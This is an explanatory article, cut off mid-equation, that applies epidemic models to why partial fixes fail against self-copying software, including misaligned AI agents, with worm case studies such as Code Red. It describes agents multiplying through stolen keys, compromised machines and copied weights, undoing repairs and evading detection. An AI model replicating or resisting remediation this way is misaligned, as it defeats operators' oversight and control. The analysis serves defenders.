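# Why partial remediation fails against self-copying software populations

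## Why copying makes a partial fix temporary

Partial remediation means repairing or removing some of the faulty programs in a population and leaving the rest. With ordinary software, the benefit is roughly proportional to the work. A company that repairs 99 of its 100 faulty servers still has only one faulty server a month later. But when programs copy themselves, the copies that a repair missed can replace the ones it removed. Computer viruses do this, as do worms, which spread between machines without a person's help. AI agents may come to do it too. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue a task. A misaligned copy is a running instance that pursues goals, or uses means, that its operators do not want.

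Suppose that 10,000 agents misbehave, and their operators find the cause and fix 9,900 of them. The other 100 can still copy themselves, so the number of misbehaving agents can grow again.

The size of the example is realistic. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) notes that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem about how fluids move. OpenAI deployed those agents on purpose, so the figure is evidence only about scale. The paper also lists ways agents could increase their own numbers. They could run more agents on stolen account keys, install a freely downloadable model on computers they have broken into, or copy out their own model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

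### Four things a fix can do

What happens to the remainder depends first on whether the fix cleaned or immunised the other 9,900. Cleaning removes a copy from its host (the machine, account or agent session in which it runs) but leaves the host as vulnerable as before. Immunising also changes the host, for instance with a patch or narrower permissions, so that copies can't get in the same way again.

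An operator can also cut off something that all the copies depend on. Many botnets (sets of infected machines under one controller) need a server to take orders from, and every copy of a closed AI model may need the servers of the company that runs it. Cutting off such a dependency stops even the copies that nobody has found, provided they have no substitute for it. Finally, an operator can remove the source, which is anything other than the copies themselves that makes new copies. It could be a contaminated backup, a person who holds the original program, or a legitimate system that keeps launching agents, a few of which go wrong.

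Real repairs mix these operations. Reinstalling a machine from a clean image cleans it, and closing the hole the worm came through also immunises it. With or without the second step, there are 9,900 fewer misaligned copies on the day of the repair. The difference appears later, and its size can be estimated with a simple model.

### The basic model

The model comes from epidemiology, where W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick developed it in the early twentieth century. Its equation has the same form as Verhulst's 1838 logistic law of population growth (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009, *Virus Spread in Networks*). Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the model to computers in 1991, and *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks* (Xu, Lu and Xu, 2012) credits them with starting the study of how computer viruses spread.

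A few years later, the IBM group restated its assumptions in *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995). In this model, a system either carries the virus or does not. Each day, an infected system has some chance of passing the virus on, usually by floppy disk at the time, and some chance that somebody notices the infection and cleans the system. Cleaning does not immunise the system, so the virus can infect it again. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible.

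Let *i* be the share of hosts that carry a copy. Each copy makes new copies at rate *b* when all other hosts are free, and defenders remove each copy at rate *g*. Copying succeeds only on a free host, and the free share is 1 − *i*. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

*di/dt* = *b i* (1 − *i*) − *g i*

The first term counts new copies and the second counts removals. A copy survives for 1/*g* on average and makes *b* copies per unit of time while hosts are plentiful, so over its life it makes

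*R*₀ = *b/g*

successors. This is the reproduction number, a concept that George MacDonald formally introduced in the early 1950s, according to *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021). What counts as a successor needs some care with AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help to add further ones, so a set of weights lying unused on a disk does not count, although it may later act as a source.

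If *R*₀ is below 1, the population shrinks to nothing. If it is above 1, the population grows until free hosts are so scarce that each copy only just replaces itself. That happens when *b*(1 − *i*) = *g*, which gives the endemic level:

*i*\* = 1 − 1/*R*₀

With *R*₀ = 5, four in five hosts carry a copy at any time. White and colleagues simulated a network of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, for which the formula gives a plateau of 80 infected machines. When they set the birth rate 10% below the death rate, the virus infected a few machines and then disappeared.

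The formula for the endemic level does not include the starting number of copies, so a population that starts with 100 copies reaches the same level as one that starts with 10,000 if *b* and *g* stay the same. Cleaning alone changes neither *b* nor *g*. Van Mieghem and colleagues show that a run of chance removals must eventually clear the last copy from any finite network, but in a well-connected network the wait grows so steeply with size that in practice nobody would see it happen.

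Models of AI agents use the same mathematics. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses this endemic-level formula, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also assumes that recovery gives no permanent immunity and treats *R*₀ as a quantity to estimate for each deployment. The value of 5 in the examples here is illustrative, not measured.

### How many hosts a fix must immunise

Now let the fix immunise a share *v* of the hosts, chosen at random. Its efficacy *e* is the fraction by which it lowers a host's chance of capture, so *e* = 1 is a perfect fix and *e* = 0 is no fix. Copying now succeeds only 1 − *ev* times as often as before, and each copy makes *R*₀(1 − *ev*) successors while few hosts carry one. The remainder dies out if that number is below 1, which requires

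*v* > (1 − 1/*R*₀)/*e*

The right-hand side is the critical coverage. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) traces the formula for a perfect vaccine to work by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and gives the version that includes efficacy as the standard correction for vaccines that protect incompletely.

With *R*₀ = 5 and a perfect fix, the operators must immunise more than 80% of hosts. If the fix is 90% effective they need 89%. If it is 75% effective the formula gives 107%, so no coverage is enough. A direct check confirms it: treat every single host, and each copy still makes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 successors. The same arithmetic for other reproduction numbers gives these requirements:

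| *R*₀ | Perfect fix | Efficacy 0.9 | Efficacy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 89% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | none is enough |
| 8 | 88% | 97% | none is enough |
| 20 | 95% | none is enough | none is enough |

For fast copiers, then, wider coverage can't stop the spread until the fix itself is effective enough. Fine and colleagues give the example of polio in India, where the standard oral vaccine protected poorly, so health workers gave repeated doses, up to 20, and used vaccines against a single strain. A rough software equivalent is to add a second, independent fix to the same host. Two independent fixes that each block 75% of attempts together block about 94%. At *R*₀ = 5, one such fix would fail even if every host had it, but using both lowers the critical coverage to about 85%.

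An inadequate fix still lowers the endemic level, by an amount that depends on how the fix falls short. In the earlier example, with *R*₀ = 5, efficacy 0.75 and every host treated, the population settles at 20% of hosts if the fix makes each host 75% harder to capture. If the fix instead works perfectly on three hosts in four and fails completely on the fourth, the population settles at 5%, because the copies can never use the protected hosts. The critical coverage is the same in both cases.

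Coverage is also measured against all the hosts that the copies could use, which may be many more than the hosts they occupy. Suppose the 10,000 agents had reached their endemic level with *R*₀ = 5. They then occupy 10,000 of 12,500 hosts, and 2,500 are free. The operators perfectly immunise the 9,900 infected hosts that they can find, which is 79.2% of all hosts, just short of the 80% required. The 100 surviving copies face the same 2,500 free hosts among the same 12,500 as before, so each still replaces itself exactly once, and the population stays at about 100. If the operators had also immunised the 2,500 free hosts, the surviving copies would have had almost no hosts to spread to.

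The result can be much better or much worse than this. If the copies could run only on the original 10,000 hosts, fully immunising 9,900 of them would be more than enough, since each surviving copy would make 0.05 successors on average. If the outbreak were young and a million hosts were vulnerable, the same 9,900 repairs would cover about 1% of them and barely slow the remaining copies. A fix applied only to visibly infected hosts can therefore succeed on 99% of them and still have a negligible effect on copying.

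All these thresholds assume that copies reach hosts at random and that fixes stay in place. Uneven networks and fixes that come undone both change the threshold. For similar reasons, Fine and colleagues warn managers of vaccination programmes against relying on a target threshold, and advise them to aim for 100% coverage, knowing they will not reach it.

### What a one-off removal buys

Suppose instead that the operators clean the 9,900 hosts and immunise none. The endemic level is unchanged, so the 100 remaining copies will eventually restore the old numbers. While hosts are plentiful, the copies grow exponentially at the rate *b* − *g*, doubling every ln 2/(*b* − *g*) units of time. Removing 90% of the population leaves a tenth, which takes about 3.3 doublings to grow back. Removing 99% takes about 6.6 doublings to undo, and removing 99.9% takes about 10.

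Each further tenfold reduction in the number of copies therefore delays recovery by the same 3.3 doublings, although the last copies are usually the hardest to find. The length of that delay depends on the speed of copying. If the remaining copies double every month, removing 99% delays recovery by more than half a year, in which the operators might write and distribute a proper patch. The delay is less than seven hours if they double every hour.

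These figures slightly understate the delay for a population that had already filled most of its hosts, because growth slows as free hosts run out. Such a population needs 6.3 doubling times to return to nine-tenths of its endemic level after a 90% removal, 9.8 after 99% and 13.1 after 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in survivors still adds only about 3.4 doubling times.

Spread also slows near the ceiling, so someone who measures the rate there may wrongly conclude that the outbreak is nearly over. At the endemic level, each copy makes only one successor on average, even when *R*₀ is 5. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a similar fall among AI agents, where the reproduction number drops below 1 as uninfected agents run out. A mass cleaning makes hosts available again, and the remaining copies go back to making several successors each.

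In early 1992, computer users carried out something close to a one-time worldwide virus removal. The Michelangelo virus would overwrite parts of the hard disk of any infected PC started on March 6, and the press predicted that it would wipe out hundreds of thousands of machines, and later millions. People rushed to buy antivirus software and checked their computers within the same few days. White and colleagues, who tracked virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, saw reports rise to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before the date. Users found Stoned, the most common virus at the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports stayed below their pre-scare level for a few months, then increased again.

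This fits the model, though it is not a clean test. Part of the dip occurred because users found some infections in March that they would otherwise have found in April. White and colleagues also describe the later rise as complicated.

Jerusalem, one of the most prevalent viruses of 1990, had almost vanished from White and colleagues' sample by 1995, and they credit Microsoft Windows rather than the scare or antivirus software. Windows often would not start on a machine with a virus of Jerusalem's type in memory, so users had to remove the virus before they could go back to work, whether or not they knew they had one. Stoned declined because it spread only through disks in a PC's first drive and had started out on 5.25-inch disks, while manufacturers were moving that drive to the 3.5-inch size. In the model, Windows raised *g* for Jerusalem and the new drives lowered *b* for Stoned, and both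 changes were permanent. White and colleagues inferred these causes from timing and, for Windows, from laboratory tests, so they are likely but not proven. As the equation predicts, the effect of the mass clean-up was temporary because it changed neither rate, while these accidental changes to the hosts did lasting damage to both viruses.

### When a remainder can die out by itself

As long as *R*₀ stays above 1 and each copy acts alone, no share short of everything is safe. Crawley and Tanaka describe an exception for copies that need one another. Ecologists know the effect from animals: in 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone, and some species decline once their numbers fall below a critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's model a population of *N* agents loses a fraction *μ* of its members in each period of length *τ*. With probability *p*(*N*) the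 agents succeed together in gaining access to new computers, and they then add *κ* new members for each existing one. On average,

*τ dN/dt* = *N* [*κ p*(*N*) − *μ*]

If the agents work independently, the chance of success is a fixed number *q*, and the population grows when *q* exceeds *μ/κ*, which is equivalent to *R*₀ > 1. This condition is the same for 100 agents as for 10,000. If collaboration raises the chance of success as the group gets larger, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks. If a sweep left fewer agents than this, the remaining ones would die out even if no one found them.

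It would be rash to rely on this exception. The 100 survivors would die out if the critical size were 500 but recover if it were 50, and Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy theory that is not meant to make precise predictions about real populations. They also expect that gains in capability may lower the critical size with each new generation of models. The exception does not apply to an agent that can sustain its own line without help.

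Survivors can also die out by luck. Consider a single copy with free hosts all around it, and let *x* be the chance that its whole line ends. Either defenders remove it before it copies itself, which has probability *g*/(*b* + *g*), or it copies itself first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *g*), and then two lines must both end:

*x* = *g*/(*b* + *g*) + *x*² *b*/(*b* + *g*)

For *R*₀ above 1, the relevant solution is *x* = *g/b* = 1/*R*₀, which is the chance that one survivor's line ends. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits this result to the statistician David Kendall. With *n* survivors, the chance that every line ends is (1/*R*₀)ⁿ. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control* gives the same approximation for several initial cases.

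With *R*₀ = 5, the chance that the outbreak dies out is 20% if one copy survives, 4% if two survive and 0.8% if three survive. With ten survivors the chance is about one in ten million, and with the 100 agents in the example it is about one in 10⁷⁰. Even if a sweep missed copies purely at random, it would have to miss fewer than one of the 10,000 on average to have a 50% chance of ending the outbreak.

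Survivors are more likely to die out by chance when *R*₀ is close to 1. At 1.1, ten survivors have a 39% chance of dying out, although 100 have only about a 1 in 14,000 chance. Partial immunisation therefore has some value even below the critical coverage. If the operators perfectly immunise 75% of hosts against copies with *R*₀ = 5, each survivor makes only 1.25 successors on average, and the chance that ten survivors die out rises from one in ten million to about 11%.

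The formula treats the survivors' fates as independent, but often they will not be. If all 100 agents survived because they ran under one forgotten account, closing that account shuts them all down at once, so the chance of extinction is much higher than the formula gives.

### Removal that does not stop

Operators who cannot immunise hosts can still bring *R*₀ below 1 by continuing to remove copies, quickly enough that the average copy makes fewer than one successor. This requires a certain speed of removal, rather than removal of a certain share of the population by a given day. If a copy makes a successor every ten days, operators must find and remove the average copy in less than ten days.

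Cleanup takes much longer when removal only slightly outpaces copying. With an average removal time of five days, the expected number of copies falls from 100 to below one in about 46 days. With nine days, it takes more than a year. Removal also has to continue to the end, because the hosts remain as open to new copies as before. If defenders who averaged five days per copy stopped after a month, about five copies would remain and the population would start growing again.

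A good average can conceal a line of copies that is still growing. Suppose defenders remove 99 of every 100 copies within hours, but the last one sits on an unmonitored system and places its successors on similar systems. That line grows as if there were no defence. The condition therefore has to hold even among the copies that defenders find hardest to see.

Early virus data suggest that organisations can keep viruses below the epidemic threshold. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White reported that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below that threshold, and that surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses carried a virus. White and colleagues found in 1995 that combining antivirus software with central incident handling substantially reduced the number of PCs affected per incident.

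Yet those same organisations still had about one virus incident per quarter for every thousand PCs, because viruses kept arriving from outside. Each arrival leads to an average of two infections, including itself, if the reproduction number is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves the corresponding result for AI agents: the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing them. Faster removal reduces the number of copies that follow each arrival, but the arrivals stop only when somebody removes the source.

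## What raises the coverage a fix needs

The formula for critical coverage assumes that a copy can reach every host equally easily, that fixes stay in place and that no copies arrive from outside. The case for continuous removal also assumes that defenders can keep up however many copies there are. Real systems can violate all four assumptions. Violating one usually raises the coverage a fix needs, and sometimes makes that coverage impossible to achieve.

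### Uneven connections

In many computer networks, a few hosts have far more connections than the rest. These hubs speed up copying in two ways. A copy that follows a random link is likely to land on a hub, because so many links lead to one, and from there it has many links to follow. Suppose that an occupied host sends an average of *c* copies along each of its links before defenders clean it. If ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of links per host and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number, then

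*R*₀ = *c* ⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩

Squaring gives hubs a lot of weight. In a network where 9,900 hosts have 10 links, 100 have 1,000, and *c* is 0.1, the average host has about 20 links. If every host had 20, *R*₀ would be 2 and a perfect fix would need to reach half of them. With the hubs, *R*₀ is about 51, and a perfect fix applied at random has to reach 98% of hosts.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) that this effect can eliminate the threshold. In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with *k* links falls off only as a power of *k*, typically between 1/*k*² and 1/*k*³, so there are hubs of every size. As the network grows, its largest hubs gain links and ⟨*k*²⟩ rises without limit. *R*₀ is therefore above 1 in a large enough network, however slowly the copies spread.

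They wanted to explain a pattern in reports of 814 computer viruses. Antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first sighting, yet viruses that survived their first two months often lasted many months more, on a tiny share of computers. In the basic model, a virus can persist at such a low level only if its *R*₀ is barely above 1, which is unlikely to be true of so many viruses. On a scale-free network, such low levels are normal. In their model, with an average of six links per host, the copies occupy about 7% of hosts at *c* = 0.1 and only 0.25% at *c* = 0.05. The explanation fits the data, but they assumed rather than measured that viruses spread over a network shaped like the Internet.

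In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated fixes on two networks with an average of six links per host. One had links spread fairly evenly, and the other was scale-free, with a few hosts having far more links than the rest. On the even network, immunising about 38% of hosts at random ended the infection. On the scale-free network, the share needed rises slowly towards 100% as the network grows, and their approximate formula gives about 81% for a million hosts and 87% for a billion. Immunising the best-connected hosts first lowered the share needed to 16% on the scale-free network but gave no advantage on the even one. In a simulation on a 6,313-node map of the Internet, immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half.

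In the example of 10,000 hosts, immunising just the 100 hubs lowers *R*₀ from 51 to about 0.5. Targeting the hubs greatly reduces the number of repairs, but the fix must reach nearly every hub. If it misses two, *R*₀ is about 1.5 and the copies persist.

### Finding the hosts that matter

Defenders need a map of the network to target hubs, but the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that they seldom have a complete one. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunisation, which doesn't require a map. Defenders pick a random host, then immunise one of its contacts, also chosen at random. In the example above, half of all links lead to a hub, so a random contact is a hub about half the time, compared with 1% for a random host.

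On scale-free networks, this method lowered the critical coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%, even on the harsh assumption that copies cross every open link. It required many enquiries, about 0.8 for every host in the network in one typical case, because many answers named a host that was already immune. Software defenders could take the contacts from connection logs. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes a comparison in which variants of the method did better than the alternatives once more than half the nodes were missing from the map.

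A host can also matter because of where its links lead. To take account of this, researchers write the network as a table with a 1 wherever two hosts have a link and a 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each further step. Copies die out if

*c* λ₁ < 1

If every host has *d* links, λ₁ is *d*. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, proved that the same eigenvalue determines the tipping point in a wide range of epidemic models, including ones in which hosts lose their immunity. A fix therefore has to lower λ₁ for the network of hosts that remain vulnerable. They note that the best hosts to immunise may include some that have few links but connect dense groups.

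The condition is more reliable for showing that a network is safe than for predicting a large outbreak. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring, where λ₁ is 2. If each host can catch the infection only once, an outbreak on a large ring stays small even when *c* λ₁ is above 1.

Bridges also matter in peer-to-peer botnets, where infected machines pass orders to one another instead of relying on a central server. Yen and Reiter (2012), in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies*, objected that earlier studies had ignored the tendency of well-connected machines to link to one another. In their simulation of the Waledac botnet's protocol, this tendency was stronger than in social networks. They also found it in traffic from 13 Storm-infected machines, though the machines' shared local network may have exaggerated it.

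Removing hubs is less effective when they link mainly to other hubs, because it takes out one connected cluster and cuts off fewer of the ordinary machines. The remaining machines can also repair the network. In Yen and Reiter's simulations, each machine that lost a neighbour could link to another one nearby, and after a random removal of 2% of machines, some botnets passed messages more efficiently than before. Removing machines that had many links but whose neighbours had few links to each other did more damage than removing hubs, and the network recovered less well. These simulations measured how well a botnet communicates, so they don't give a critical coverage for copying. They do show that a plan based on the network before a takedown may overestimate the takedown's effect.

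Unevenness can also help defenders. Copies tend to reach the most exposed hosts first, so operators who immunise each host as they clean it will protect those hosts early, even without a map of the network. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, calculated this effect for diseases that leave lasting immunity. With *R*₀ = 5 and contact rates whose standard deviation equals their mean, their formula puts the threshold at about 42% of the population, compared with 80% when contact rates are uniform. The benefit disappears if operators clean hosts without immunising them.

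### Unfixed hosts that lie close together

When *R*₀ = 5, the basic formula requires a fix to reach 80% of hosts, but copies can persist at well above that coverage if the unfixed hosts are clustered. Suppose a fix reaches 95% of hosts. If the other 5% are scattered at random, one in twenty of their links leads to another unfixed host, so each copy makes 0.25 successors and the population dies out. If half of their links lead to one another, each copy makes 2.5 successors, and the population settles at 60% of the unfixed hosts, or 3% of all hosts.

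Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, give the general rule. They measure clustering with an index *h*, which is 0 when fixed and unfixed hosts mix at random and 1 when no links run between the two groups. At coverage *v*, a neighbour of an unfixed host is also unfixed with probability (1 − *v*) + *vh*. Multiplying this by *R*₀ and setting the result to 1 gives the critical coverage of a perfect fix:

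*v* = (1 − 1/*R*₀) / (1 − *h*)

With *R*₀ = 5, the required coverage rises from 80% to 89% at *h* = 0.1, and to 100% at *h* = 0.2. In general, only complete coverage works once *h* reaches 1/*R*₀, so the faster the copies spread, the less clustering they need to survive.

If the fix is imperfect, more clustering can make an outbreak smaller. In one of Hiraoka and colleagues' examples, with *R*₀ = 3, 80% coverage and a vaccine that blocked 75% of infections, the outbreak was largest at *h* = 0.62, reaching 24% of the population. Stronger clustering reduced its size because the infection spread less easily to the vaccinated majority. The index *h* also doesn't capture all of the structure that affects spread. In *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024), the critical value for transmission ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 while *h* stayed at 0.5.

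One badly covered group can keep copies spreading throughout a network. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, prove that if copies can sustain themselves inside one community, the whole network is above its epidemic threshold. They tested this on a map of contacts between residents of Haslemere, an English town, which they divided into eight communities. At the spreading rate they chose, two communities could not have sustained an infection alone, but it persisted in all eight because the other six kept reinfecting those two.

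Measles provides the best evidence from outside the models. In *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) assumed an *R*₀ of 15 and successful vaccination of 95% of people. Each case led to 0.75 others when unvaccinated people were spread evenly and 1.29 when they were strongly clustered. In simulations, strong clustering raised the chance that one imported case would start an outbreak from about zero to 23%. They also describe a 2014 outbreak of 380 cases in an Amish community in Ohio where coverage may have been as low as 8%, although more than 92% of the state's kindergarten children had been vaccinated. According to *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands*, clustering has also led to repeated outbreaks in that country, despite some of the highest national coverage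 in Europe.

Unfixed software probably clusters too, because whatever keeps a fix from one host often keeps it from neighbouring hosts. They may have the same owner, run the same outdated system or sit on the same isolated network. Truelove and colleagues advise health authorities to focus on overall coverage while it is well below target, and on the clusters once it is close. The same order makes sense for software. Operators who have fixed 95% of hosts therefore need to know where the other 5% are before they can tell whether that coverage is enough.

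### Fixes that come undone

Misaligned copies might also reverse repairs, for instance by restoring an old configuration or regaining permissions that the operators had withdrawn. Let *q* be the rate at which copies retake a fixed host, as a fraction of the rate for an unfixed one. If the operators fix every host, each copy makes *qR*₀ successors while copies are rare. The copies therefore persist if

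*q* > 1/*R*₀

With *R*₀ = 5, the limit is 20%. At *q* = 0.3, each copy makes 1.5 successors, and the population settles at a third of all hosts even though every host has the fix.

The arithmetic is the same as for an imperfect fix, with *q* in place of 1 − *e*. But *q* depends partly on what the copies do after the repair, so a test on the day of release can underestimate it. At *R*₀ = 5, a fix that lets through 10% of attempts would be good enough, but if the copies then found a way to reverse it and *q* rose to 0.3, the fix would fail at any coverage.

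Whether repeating a poor repair helps depends on how the repair fails. Gutierrez and Gog (2026), in *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination*, compare two kinds of immunity after infection. In the first, each recovery either protects the host completely or does nothing, and the outbreak always ends because it runs out of vulnerable hosts. In the second, every recovered host remains partly vulnerable. If that vulnerability is above 1/*R*₀, the infection never ends, and every host catches it repeatedly. A patch that installs correctly on seven machines in ten gives the first kind of immunity, so operators can keep reinstalling it on machines that copies retake. Reinstalling doesn't help if the patch only makes each attack less likely to succeed, because every patched machine stays partly vulnerable.

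Fixes can also lapse without an opponent undoing them, as when somebody rebuilds a server from an old image. Operators then have to keep repairing hosts just to maintain their coverage. If fixes last 100 days on average, a formula in *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (2022) implies that operators must fix unfixed hosts at a daily rate above (*R*₀ − 1)/100. With *R*₀ = 5, they must fix each unfixed host within 25 days on average. In a population of 12,500 hosts, that means 100 repairs a day for as long as copies might return.

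If the copies remove fixes from the hosts around them, fixes disappear faster when there are more copies. The same repair effort might then be enough against a few remaining copies but fail against a large population.

### Copies that arrive from outside

Even a fix that passes all these tests can't drive the population to zero for good if copies keep arriving. Suppose that *s* copies arrive each day, that a copy survives for an average of *T* days, and that each makes *R* successors, with *R* below 1. The expected number of copies then settles at

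*sT* / (1 − *R*)

With one arrival a day and an average survival of five days, there are about 50 copies at *R* = 0.9 and 10 at *R* = 0.5. Wider coverage lowers *R*, but even at *R* = 0 about five copies remain, and the system would be free of copies less than 1% of the time. This applies when each arrival brings its own host, as a restored backup or a newly connected laptop does, because immunising every existing host doesn't keep such arrivals out. The PlugX worm returns from infected USB drives in a similar way.

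Arrivals are more dangerous when coverage is below the critical level, because any one of them may start a lasting outbreak. In Truelove and colleagues' clustered population, each arrival had a 23% chance of doing so. If one arrived each week after a clean sweep, the chance of at least one such outbreak within four weeks would be about 65%.

Montalbán and colleagues define herd immunity as a state in which a new introduction doesn't set off an outbreak. Defenders can reach that state while new copies keep arriving, but they can't keep the number of copies at zero.

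### A limit on daily removals

The basic model lets defenders remove a fixed fraction of the copies each day, however many there are. A real team has only so many people, tools and hours. Suppose that *N* copies grow at rate *r* and the team can remove at most *H* a day. While free hosts are plentiful and the team works at its limit,

*dN/dt* = *rN* − *H*

Growth and removal balance at *N* = *H/r*. Below this tipping size the team wins, and above it the copies multiply faster than the team can remove them. For copies that double every day, *r* is ln 2, or about 0.693. A team that can remove 6,930 copies a day therefore has a tipping size of about 10,000. Its results depend heavily on when it starts:

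| Copies at the start | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 11,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 138,000 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 1,290,000 |

A team that can remove every copy in a day if it starts at 5,000 copies will never finish if it starts one doubling later, at 10,000. After another doubling, at 20,000, it would need to remove 13,860 copies a day just to stop the growth. The capacity required doubles each time the team waits for the population to double.

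Under these conditions, a one-off mass removal can shrink the population enough for operators to eliminate it. If they delete 9,900 of 10,000 copies, the other 100 produce about 69 new ones on the first day. A team that can remove more than that each day will eventually finish, provided it can still find the copies. But the last 100 may have survived because they are hard to find, in which case *H* falls along with *N*.

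Growth slows as uninfected hosts run short, so an outbreak that overwhelms the team levels off at a high number of copies. Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable hosts, and the same team removes the average copy within a day when it isn't overloaded. In a small outbreak, each copy makes only 0.69 successors on average, so the copies die out. But if the number of copies ever passes about 11,300, it climbs to about 88,700 and stays there.

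Models of limited treatment show the same pattern, called a backward bifurcation. In *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021), only severe cases need treatment and hospitals can treat a limited number. If that number is small, a large outbreak can persist even with *R*₀ below 1, although a smaller one would die out. *Stability and bifurcation analysis of a SIR model with saturated incidence rate* (2015) replaces the sudden limit with a treatment rate that levels off gradually as cases rise, and describes other models in which a stable infected state exists alongside an infection-free one. These results are theoretical and concern diseases, but they imply that a software fix's success against small outbreaks is weak evidence that it would work against a large one.

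Partial immunisation helps here even where it could not end the outbreak alone. If the operators perfectly immunise 37% of the 100,000 hosts, the copies can produce at most 6,930 new ones a day, and the same team eliminates them from any starting number.

### Where these models are weak

In a new outbreak, nobody knows the rates that these formulas need. An operator who estimates *R*₀ at 3 when it is 5 will aim for 67% coverage and need 80%. The contact network is even harder to observe, and a rough substitute can mislead. *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (Mao, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing whom to immunise, using neighbourhoods taken from five real networks. Artificial networks that matched the real ones only in the number of links per host gave an incorrect ranking of the eight methods. Even an accurate count of every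 host's connections may therefore not show which hosts to fix first.

The formulas also describe averages in large populations. Yen and Reiter point out that many botnets have only a few hundred or a few thousand machines, and that defenders care most about the early stages, when chance has a large effect.

Adaptive opponents are the most serious problem, because the models treat the rates and the network as given. Yen and Reiter's simulated botnets rewired themselves after a takedown. Copies might also slow down to avoid detection, or learn to recognise which hosts lack the fix. In the basic model, a population dies out at 80% coverage because its copies waste four attempts in five on fixed hosts. Copies that could find the unfixed hosts with no extra time or effort would each go on making five successors until those hosts ran out, so the critical coverage would be 100%.

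## Code Red, WannaCry and how fast patches spread

The Code Red worm of July 2001 is a good test of these models because researchers recorded both its spread and the patching that followed. It attacked a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had published a patch at least three weeks earlier. The worm lived only in memory, so restarting a host cleaned it, but the host could be reinfected minutes later unless somebody had immunised it by installing the patch.

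### The outbreak and its return

The first version of Code Red appeared on July 12 and spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. On July 19 a new version began choosing addresses at random. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy monitored a large block of Internet addresses that held no vulnerable machines, and identified infected machines by their unsolicited attempts to connect to it. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and the rate peaked at over 2,000 new infections a minute. So many copies were searching for targets that some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

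The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to copy itself only from the 1st to the 19th of each month. Defenders had twelve days before it was due to start again. From July 24, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines a day from the original 359,000. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return.

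Code Red did return on August 1, helped by infected machines whose clocks were wrong. By the end of that day, about 275,000 addresses were spreading it, or 77% of the July figure. The patched share rose sharply only after the worm returned, from 32% to 64%. Patching a third of the machines had shrunk the second outbreak roughly in proportion but had not prevented it.

Patching rates also varied by country. By August 14, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in Korea and 13% in China. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which suggested to Moore and colleagues that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Such users would not have known that a warning to people who ran web servers applied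 to them.

CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, began competing with Code Red for machines on August 4. It shut down on October 1, as its author had planned, and Code Red then became more common again.

### Adding patching and congestion to the curve

The logistic curve fits the first half of July 19 well. It implies that by 19:00 UTC the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine online. But it can't explain why infection attempts fell during the last few hours before midnight, when the worm could still spread.

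Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall with two additions, which give their two-factor model its name. People were patching, filtering and disconnecting machines throughout the day, including machines that the worm had not yet reached. And the flood of connection attempts probably overloaded some routers, which slowed every copy down. Let *S* be the number of vulnerable machines, *I* the number now spreading the worm, *R* the number removed after infection, *Q* the number protected before infection, and *N* the total. The model is

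*dS/dt* = −*β*(*t*) *S I* − *dQ/dt*

*dR/dt* = *γ I*

*dQ/dt* = *μ S* (*I* + *R*)

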